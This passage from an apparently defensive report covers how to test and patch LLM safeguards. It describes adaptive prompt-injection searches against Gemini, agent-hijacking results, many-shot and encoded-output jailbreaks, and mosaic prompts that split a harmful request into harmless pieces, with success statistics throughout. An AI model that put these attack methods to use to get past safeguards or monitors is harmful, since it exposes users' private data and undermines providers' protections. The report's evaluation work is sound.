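Held-out attacks become a less reliable test once a developer uses them to choose a patch. If a developer makes ten candidate patches and ships the one that scores best on the held-out attacks, that score is probably a little higher than it would be on new attacks. The final test therefore needs attacks that played no part in the choice.

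The results of a test with an adaptive attacker depend heavily on who the attacker is. Willison (2026) pointed out that 6,000 failed public attempts at a prompt injection don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. Passing is much stronger evidence if the developer also publishes what the attackers knew and how long they tried.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

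*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. In the tests, a conversation with Google's Gemini model contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini puts the private information into an email to the attacker or into a calendar event the attacker shares. The attacker never sees the conversation, so the same planted text has to work in hundreds of different conversations.

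Three programs searched for effective texts. TAP used a language model to rewrite the instructions repeatedly, kept the most promising versions, and worked only from Gemini's responses. Actor-Critic also rewrote the instructions in plain language, but received an estimate of how likely Gemini was to comply. Beam Search added random tokens and kept those that made compliance more likely. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one program in every setting found a text that worked in over 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

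The researchers then tried eight defences. Four of them changed what the model read:

- examples of prompt injection
- markers inserted throughout the outside text
- a paraphrase of the outside text
- a final warning not to reveal private information

The other four were meant to detect attacks. One filtered out improbable strings of text, and another had Gemini review its own response. The last two were classifiers, which compared the response with either the outside text or the user's request.

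The team first used attacks developed against the undefended model. The warning worked much better than the other three changes to the prompt, and the detectors had middling results. The team set the filter for improbable text to block 1% of harmless material, but the best attack still succeeded over 90% of the time.

Next, the researchers ran the search programs against the defended model. The new attacks did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of program and defence, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the programs misleading feedback without making the model much safer. An adaptive attack may fail simply because the search gets stuck, so developers should replay old attacks as well as search for new ones.

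### What adversarial training added

For Gemini 2.5, Google generated many thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses that ignored the planted instructions and completed the user's task. It trained the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The team then ran new searches against the trained model:

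| Planted in | Search program | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but very unevenly. Random-token attacks almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, so the training carried over to a task it had not covered. Plain-language attacks remained much more effective. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0.

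An earlier, weaker test made the new model look much more robust. Before the new searches, the team tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0, using five tools that the training had left out. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% is only a rough measure of how much adapting the attacks to the new model raises their success rate.

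Even the adaptive test probably overstates the benefit of the training somewhat, because the same three programs also helped produce the training attacks. The test attacks were new, but none came from a family of attacks held out of training.

In the calendar test, the simplest defence, a warning never to reveal private information, did more than the training. Adaptive TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% of the time when the warning was combined with the trained model. But the warning could get in the way of users who want to share private information with someone they trust. The researchers also think it probably suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and may work less well against longer attacks.

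Google found no noticeable loss of general ability, a common side effect of adversarial training in earlier work.

### New attacks on agents that resisted the old ones

The US government institute now called CAISI had already reported a similar gap in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack channels in which hostile text is meant to divert an agent from its task. The upgraded model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor.

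CAISI and red teamers from Britain's AISI then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the workplace tasks, and tested them on the remaining workplace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, even though the team had developed them only in the workplace one. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular product.

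This result means that the drop in success on known attacks was a poor guide to what a few skilled people could do. The earlier repairs were still useful, because an attacker who only copied published techniques would have failed far more often than before.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks rarely succeeded against three defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. However, the fixed test covered 420 cases and the adaptive test only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the increase comes from this selection. The researchers also found that adversarial training was brittle when its examples left out some attack strategies, which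 may help explain Gemini's uneven results.

Jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request in a fixed way now rarely work against some leading models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried ciphers, split-up requests, role-play templates and similar disguises about 47,000 times on each of two Claude models. They worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time on Fable 5. A version of TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) that rewrote harmful requests in response to the model's answers succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

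Filtering a model's output with ordinary application code has held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds and changed its strategy as it went. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out. It is much harder to write one for advice about weapons, which could be worded in countless ways.

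### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

A test with a held-out family costs less than hiring adaptive attackers. The developer removes every example of one family of attacks from the training data, trains the defence on the rest, and tests it on the missing family. The developer then repeats this with each of the other families, because a single family might happen to be easy to stop.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a small language model, trained as a jailbreak detector, on jailbreak types left out of its training data. Results varied between types, partly because removing a common type leaves fewer examples to learn from. A poor result can therefore mean either that the omitted type is unlike the ones in the training data or that the detector had too little data.

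*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the missing attacks on average, with no false positives. But all four families have the same narrow goal, so the detector may catch an unfamiliar technique just by recognising the goal. Each test also had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

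*AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which earlier tokens influence the next one. Trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks with computer-generated strings to the training data raised the average only to 96.6%. Recognising the goal may also explain why the extra examples helped so little, since a disguised request is still a harmful request. Both versions had an over-refusal rate of about 10%, a considerable drawback if the product often handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

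Prompt injection defences can't rely on recognising harmful subjects in this way. An instruction to forward a document is normal from the user but an attack from a stranger, so the defence has to work out who gave it. Good results on unseen jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop unseen prompt injections.

Researchers can imitate a new attack by leaving out one family of published attacks when they develop a patch, but a new attack may have less in common with the remaining families than the omitted family does. The test is still worth running because a patch that fails it is very unlikely to do better against a new attack.

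### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. A patch that cuts the success rate tenfold makes an attacker need about ten times as many tries, which is a large obstacle if tries are expensive but a very small one if they are free.

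Attempts are rarely independent, partly because some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries in each situation it succeeds at least once in only 43% of them, and more tries cannot raise that above 50%.

CAISI's agent tests showed this effect. On five hostile tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. With independent attempts, it would have been almost exactly 100%. Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show the same pattern:

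| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula can also underestimate the risk from attackers who improve with practice, as participants in Anthropic's public challenge probably did.

The average success rate across tasks can hide the cases that matter most. CAISI found that a task in which the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program had a high success rate and could have let the attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. The large-scale data theft task succeeded much less often, but CAISI still considered it serious. A patch could improve the average by stopping the harmless emails without stopping the malicious program.

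Newer models do much better on these measures. The Decoder reports that in a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the usual calculation for a test with no successes, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

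### How account bans limit the number of attempts

Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed that nothing limits the attacker's attempts. In a real product, the provider may notice repeated failures and ban the account. Suppose an attack works 0.05% of the time, and each failure has a 2% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker will then make about 49 attempts per account on average, and the chance of success before a ban is

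0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.02) ≈ 2.4%

This is much better than the 39% chance over 1,000 unrestricted tries, but someone with 20 accounts would again have a 39% chance. Bans therefore help only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get and the provider can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

For prompt injection, the number of possible victims matters more than the number of accounts. An attacker who sends the same hostile email to 1,000 people gets up to 1,000 tries, but only one through each victim's account. Limiting repeated failures by one user would not catch this, so the provider has to look for the same text across many users.

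### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may want to know what would happen after 1,000 attempts without paying for 1,000 attempts on every question. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate this. They assume that each harmful question has its own fixed chance of yielding to an attack, and use a flexible curve (a Beta distribution) to describe how these chances vary. If an attack has succeeded on a share *S*(*n*) of the questions after *n* tries, the forecast for a larger number *N* is

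*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Fitting the curve to the small test gives the exponent *α*. If many questions are very hard to break, *α* is low and the attacker gains only slowly from extra attempts.

For Opus 4.5, the attack failure rate fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, a multiplier of 0.56. As a rough illustration, if another tenfold increase had the same effect, the failure rate would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts, and attackers would succeed 79% of the time. That 79% may be too low, because the decline was speeding up from a multiplier of 0.70 between one attempt and ten.

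In experiments on 159 harmful questions, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per question to forecast the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each question's measured success rate and assumed that attempts were independent, was off by 12 points and usually underestimated the risk. It treats a question with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break.

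They also found that the attack most likely to succeed on one try may not be the most likely to succeed over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly altered letters did worse at first than a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, the random method had succeeded on 93% of the questions, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. A developer who ranked the two by a single try would have patched first against the trained attacker, the weaker of the two over many tries.

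These forecasts become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a simple curve, and attributes an apparent change in the curve at high numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. Forecasting to ten times the number of attempts tested has some experimental support, but forecasting from 100 attempts to a million would need much more.

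*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the slightly different problem of using a small trial, which may produce no harmful answers, to predict how bad the worst prompt will be when users send many more. The researchers measure the probability *p*, however small, that each prompt in the trial produces a particular harmful answer. They then convert only the ten highest probabilities to scores, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts.

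Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a 4.6% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A trial of 1,000 prompts with one answer each could easily miss this danger.

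Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is precise enough to distinguish a remote risk from a likely one, but not to compare two similar patches. Across their main tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

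The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to the model. Attackers have more reason to change their prompts after a patch, so a forecast based on last month's attacks could be far too low. The method is better suited to estimating how often ordinary use or a known attack will cause trouble.

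### When refusals look like robustness

If a patched classifier blocked half of all requests at random, an attack that worked 10% of the time would work 5% of the time, although the classifier had learned nothing about attacks.

Franco's study shows how much this can affect a comparison between models. It tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. One attack, TAP, searched through many rewrites of a request, while the other made one attempt at persuasion, such as giving a professional reason for the request. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed the answer was harmful.

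| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP success, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion success, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion success, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally safe against TAP among attempts that got an answer. Fable 5 looks considerably safer only when the comparison includes attempts that got no answer. Against persuasion, Fable 5 is much safer either way, so its advantage there doesn't come only from refusing more often.

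Franco rightly concludes that refusal rates and robustness are different quantities, but the figures for answered attempts also need careful interpretation. A model that correctly refuses the most obvious attacks will answer mainly the subtler ones, which may make its success rate on answered attempts look worse. Refusing harmful requests is also the purpose of the safeguard, and is a defect only if the model refuses harmless requests too. The study used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether this happened.

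The remedy is to also test harmless requests, including difficult ones close to the blocked subject. A developer can then adjust the old and new versions to the same false positive rate before comparing them, much as Peng and colleagues did with their classifier. If the patch has no advantage at that rate, lowering the old classifier's threshold would have given the same protection.

### Rechecking old attacks after every update

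Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. AI developers need them for safeguards too, because retraining a model can weaken its resistance to an attack that an earlier patch stopped.

Franco found signs of this between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The success rate of one-shot persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, while TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A single overall score would not have shown both changes.

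Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker could account for some of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all the changes, because a stronger attacker should not have made the child safety result better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has mixed results. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection.

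Some changes in a model's behavior are deliberate. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. An old test that counted all help with this task as a failure would wrongly show a regression. Developers have to update the expected answers when their policy changes, and should say when they do.

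Updating a model can also break a classifier that reads its embeddings, even if the classifier itself has not changed. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied such classifiers and found that even a small update can change the embeddings, which may make the classifier fail without any obvious sign. The researchers recommend retraining these classifiers after every model update and warn against relying on their confidence scores to detect failures. The probe in Anthropic's production-grade system could have the same problem, since it reads the model's internal signals.

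Monitoring live traffic is a poor substitute for replaying attacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the pattern of a classifier's scores changes. The monitor missed a set of adversarial inputs in 38 of 40 runs because the attack had pushed their scores down to the level of harmless text. When the monitor used scores from a classifier the attack had not targeted, it raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. A second classifier may therefore help, but the monitor still missed the inputs in most runs.

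Replaying each old attack once isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce different responses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times, and for nearly one in five prompts, the responses ranged from the lowest possible harm score to the highest. If an old attack still works 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing it, while ten replays have less than a 3% chance. Replaying 500 old attacks ten times each would take 5,000 queries, which a developer can easily run before every release.

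### A test protocol to publish with a patch

A developer could publish the results of the following tests without revealing any attack prompts:

1. Before making the patch, set aside some variants of the reported attack, at least one whole family of other attacks, and a collection of harmless requests. Don't use them to choose between candidate patches.

2. Run every test on both the release version and the version it replaces. State which other protections are switched on.

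3. Replay the reported attack and all earlier ones at least ten times each. List any old attack that has started working again.

4. Have people who did not make the patch write new wordings and variants. Report these results separately from the replays and from the results on the held-out family.

5. Give adaptive attackers a description of the patch and a fixed budget of time and queries. Include the person who found the original flaw, if they are willing, and at least one automated attacker that played no part in training. Report how much effort the first success took, or the whole budget if nobody succeeded.

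6. Publish success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for each type of harm, with the number of cases behind each figure. Measure these with account bans switched off, then report separately how many attempts an account typically makes before the provider bans it.

7. Report false positives on ordinary requests and on difficult harmless ones before and after the patch. Include requests that got no answer or went to a weaker model.

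8. Repeat the tests after each update to the model, the classifier or the surrounding product, and add any newly reported attacks to the collection.

The replays and automated tests should take hours, while the adaptive attackers may need days or weeks. A developer shouldn't leave a serious flaw open in the meantime. The developer could ship the patch once it passes the quick tests, describe it as provisional, and publish the remaining results when they are ready.

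## Theoretical arguments about when fast patching is enough

How much a developer gains by shipping a provisional patch early depends partly on how long attackers have already been using the flaw. If they succeed at a steady rate until the developer stops them, then

expected harm = successful misuses per day × harm per success × (days undetected + days to fix)

### Days undetected and days to fix

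Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 10 times a day and each success does one unit of harm.

| | Days undetected | Days to fix | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 110 |
| Repair takes two hours | 10 | 0.08 | about 101 |
| Detection takes two days | 2 | 1 | 30 |

Each day the developer saves, on either detection or repair, prevents 10 units of harm. Faster detection can prevent more harm in this example only because detection takes ten days and repair takes one. A company that needs four months to repair a reported flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, could also save many days by repairing it faster.

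Peng and colleagues list conditions that determine how well rapid response can prevent serious misuse. The developer has to notice new jailbreaks and respond to them in time, each failure has to be fairly low-stakes, and the repair has to work against new attacks.

Timely detection is harder than the formula suggests, because attackers influence how long they go unnoticed. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each successful attack. It will notice after 100 successes on average, which takes ten days at 10 a day and 100 days at one a day. A slower attacker therefore does as much harm before detection, on average, as a faster one. Raising the chance of noticing each success to 5% would reduce this harm by lowering the average to 20 successes. Peng and colleagues add that monitoring helps most if the people who discover jailbreaks are mostly benevolent and use methods similar to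 those of malicious attackers.

The formula also leaves out the chance that a patch fails to end the attacks. Suppose each patch has a 50% chance of ending them, and that otherwise the attackers switch at once to a variant that takes just as long to detect and fix. The developer will need two rounds of patching on average, and the expected harm doubles from 110 to 220. With a broader patch that takes three days to make but ends the attacks 80% of the time, the expected harm would be 130 / 0.8, or about 163. The slower patch is better here, although a developer could also ship the quick one first and replace it later. Real attackers need time to find a variant, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm from using a narrow patch.

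### When one success is too many

Rapid response usually starts after an attack has succeeded. If that attack is catastrophic, patching faster can only prevent later attacks. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

The same problem appears more gradually when only a few successes are dangerous. Suppose one success in 1,000 leads to a disaster. With 110 successes, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^110, or about 10%. If faster detection cuts the number of successes to 30, the chance falls to 3% for one flaw. But if 20 such flaws turn up in a year, attackers will still have 600 successes, and the chance of a disaster that year will be about 45%.

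Fast patching can prevent more harm than the formula implies when a catastrophe requires prolonged help from a model. Suppose someone needs 30 days of help to build a weapon. A jailbreak that works for 11 days is not enough, so the patch may prevent all of the harm. Anthropic has a similar reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in biology. However, the attacker keeps the answers from those 11 days and could finish the project with three such jailbreaks, one after another. To prevent this, the developer would have to ban the attacker as well as fix each flaw, or make the next jailbreak much harder to find.

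Peng and colleagues also think it matters whether people try a new jailbreak on trivial requests first, such as getting a model to repeat a swear word. If they do, the developer gets a nearly harmless warning. An attacker who tells nobody about a technique and saves it for one dangerous request gives no warning. For subjects where a single answer could be disastrous, the developer therefore needs to find the flaw through red teaming or keep the ability out of the attacker's reach.

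### Models that people have already downloaded

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once copies are widespread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer may never learn of a successful attack, and a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it. In the example above, 10 successes a day over two years would do 7,300 units of harm. Attackers may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the safeguards from their own copy.

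The developer therefore has to make the most important repairs before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept the training in general programming.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version of the model trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the public still got a far more capable hacking tool than Kimi K3. Much of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill.

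Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend the limits of what anyone can do in hacking, which is a narrower aim than making the model safe. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on this test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later, less reassuring test, in which the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks). Neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted, and about five months later anyone could download a model with similar results.

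In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. So even if Anthropic or OpenAI fixed every hacking jailbreak within an hour, attackers would probably have similar abilities within months from an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Those months are still valuable if defenders use them to repair their own software. Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help with this, because they let more organisations inspect their own systems, including older ones that get little attention.

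Removing the training data for a skill should stop more people from using it than teaching the model to refuse would, though not a well-funded group. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and the next jailbreak can unlock it. If the data was removed, anyone who wants the skill has to train it back in, which takes data and computing power.

### Whether the flaws run out

Patching a hosted model stops attacks, but the model only becomes much safer if the developer can find and fix its remaining flaws faster than attackers find them. Software security experts have argued for years about whether this is possible.

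The security expert Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. In a comparison quoted by OODA Loop, fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of them if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. Schneier (2014) wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the dispute over whether governments should disclose flaws or keep them as weapons depends on how flaws are distributed. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all and have them fixed.

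*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. It also quotes Schneier's view that flaws are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easily found ones greatly improves security. Both claims can be true, because a program can have endless flaws and still become much harder to break. Similarly, AISI needed far longer to jailbreak the newer of two systems for biological misuse.

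The early evidence on software was discouraging. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out from the data that flaws in a given program are discovered at a constant rate over long periods, as one would expect if fixing them hardly reduced the supply. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found more hopeful evidence that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were running out. A later analysis with more data also found that they were running out, but that this began later and happened more slowly than Ozment first estimated.

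Slow depletion of vulnerabilities is a particular problem for AI developers because they often replace their leading models. A new model may keep some old weaknesses and add others, and new features add more. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) describes a similar problem in software, where intensive work can make flaws scarce in one well-studied program, but there is an enormous amount of other code and more is always being written. An AI company might likewise block nearly all known attacks on one narrow product while its other products stay easy to break.

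#### Why disclosure costs less for a hosted model

Rescorla also asked when telling the software company about a flaw reduces harm. Publishing a fix teaches criminals about the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Let *C*pub be the harm they do after publication, *C*priv the extra harm done by a small group that discovers the flaw first and keeps it secret, and *p* the chance that criminals would rediscover the flaw if the finder said nothing. Disclosure then reduces expected harm only if

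*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If *C*priv is 20 and *C*pub is 100, *p* must exceed 83%. Rescorla thought rediscovery might be much rarer than that, in which case many flaws would be better left alone.

This argument is much weaker for a hosted AI model, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once and keep the attack secret. If *C*pub falls to 1, *p* only has to exceed about 5%. The argument becomes strong again if the technique leaks and still works on other companies' models or on downloaded copies.

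#### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 the research organisation RAND published data on a collection of software flaws that were unknown to the public when a private group found or acquired them. CyberScoop reports that others had discovered 0.87% of such flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. RAND's data also measured how often flaws became public, so they would miss a flaw that a second group had found and kept secret.

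If jailbreaks behaved like these flaws, hurrying to fix a privately reported one would achieve little, because at the 90-day rate the chance that someone else finds it during a ten-day repair is about 0.1%. But low overlap would also mean that defenders were mostly fixing flaws attackers would not have found, while attackers kept using others.

Overlap is probably higher for jailbreaks, because people can look for them in ordinary language without reading any code, and many of them think of the same ideas, such as role play. Two groups discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack almost simultaneously. This is only one case, but overlap of this kind makes quick patching worthwhile.

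Rescorla's analysis assumed that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found were often the ones other people found too. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The question matters for AI developers because a patch helps most when it removes the flaw an attacker would have tried next.

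A developer could estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the flaws it finds with those outsiders report. Suppose its automated attacker finds 40 attack techniques and outsiders separately report 20, 10 of which the developer had already found. The developer found half of the outsiders' techniques, so it has perhaps found half of all techniques, which would put the total at about 80. If it had found only one of the 20, the estimate would be 800.

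This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that every technique is equally easy to find. If both groups find the easy ones first, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The answer also depends on what counts as one flaw. There are practically unlimited prompts that use a cipher, but a developer can block them all by closing the gap they exploit. Geer's arithmetic therefore supports patching the shared cause, even when the individual attacks are countless.

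### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several mathematical results show that, under certain assumptions, no model or filter can stop every attack. How much these results imply for patching depends on those assumptions.

#### Small chances of bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

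*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the badly behaved part and *α* is its share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. The researchers prove that if *α* is above zero and the two parts remain distinguishable, some prompt can make the model behave almost entirely like *P*₋.

The mechanism is like updating a belief on evidence. Text typical of *P*₋ makes it more likely that the rest of the document comes from *P*₋ too, and the model continues accordingly. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of *P*₋ by *e*^*β* on average, where *β* measures how different the two parts are. After *n* sentences, the odds are roughly

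*α* / (1 − *α*) × *e*^(*βn*)

If *β* is 1 and *α* is one in a million, an attacker needs about 19 sentences to reach odds of 99 to 1. If further training cuts *α* to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 26. Making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer in ordinary use therefore forces the attacker to add only seven sentences. The values are invented, but this weak relationship follows from the mathematics and helps explain why a model that almost never misbehaves by accident can still be easy to jailbreak.

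Wolf and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a fixed safety instruction placed before the conversation makes an attack harder, but a long enough prompt can still overcome it. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, looks much like the attack in their proof.

The proof does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, though nobody knows how to confirm that it has. It also covers only a model with no separate classifier screening its input. A classifier would easily catch nineteen sentences of openly hostile text, and a prompt length limit could stop attacks that need longer prompts.

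#### Codes and harmless pieces

Filters also have limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge all the code a model might write. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it does something forbidden. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but antivirus companies face much the same difficulty in practice.

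Their second proof concerns a filter that checks a model's answers. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter doesn't know the code. It also requires the filter to treat a coded version of a forbidden answer as forbidden.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A, which is allowed, and B, which is forbidden. A user might have agreed with the model to swap them, so that A means B. The filter can't detect such a swap, so it can't safely allow A. The proof extends this reasoning to all answers up to a given length and shows that the filter must allow everything or nothing.

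This is a sound objection to claims of perfect filtering, but a much weaker one to filters that stop most attacks. An attacker could make an innocent sentence stand for a particular forbidden recipe only if they already knew the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to rely on general methods such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a developer can block, though this inconveniences some legitimate users. Models also make mistakes with encoded text, as Claude Opus 4 did on disguised science questions.

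Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids one of the proof's assumptions because it also reads the prompt, which often explains the code. But Glukhov and colleagues argue that if the instructions are complicated enough, the only way to find out what they do may be to run them.

They also describe an attack that needs no code, the mosaic prompt, in which the user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them later. Someone building ransomware, for example, could request a function that encrypts files, which many legitimate programs also have. A better classifier can't prevent this if it judges each conversation separately and every piece is harmless. The attacker must know how to assemble the pieces, so the method is more useful to experts than to beginners. The researchers recommend access controls and monitoring of users, which are standard in computer security.

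#### Filters weaker than the model

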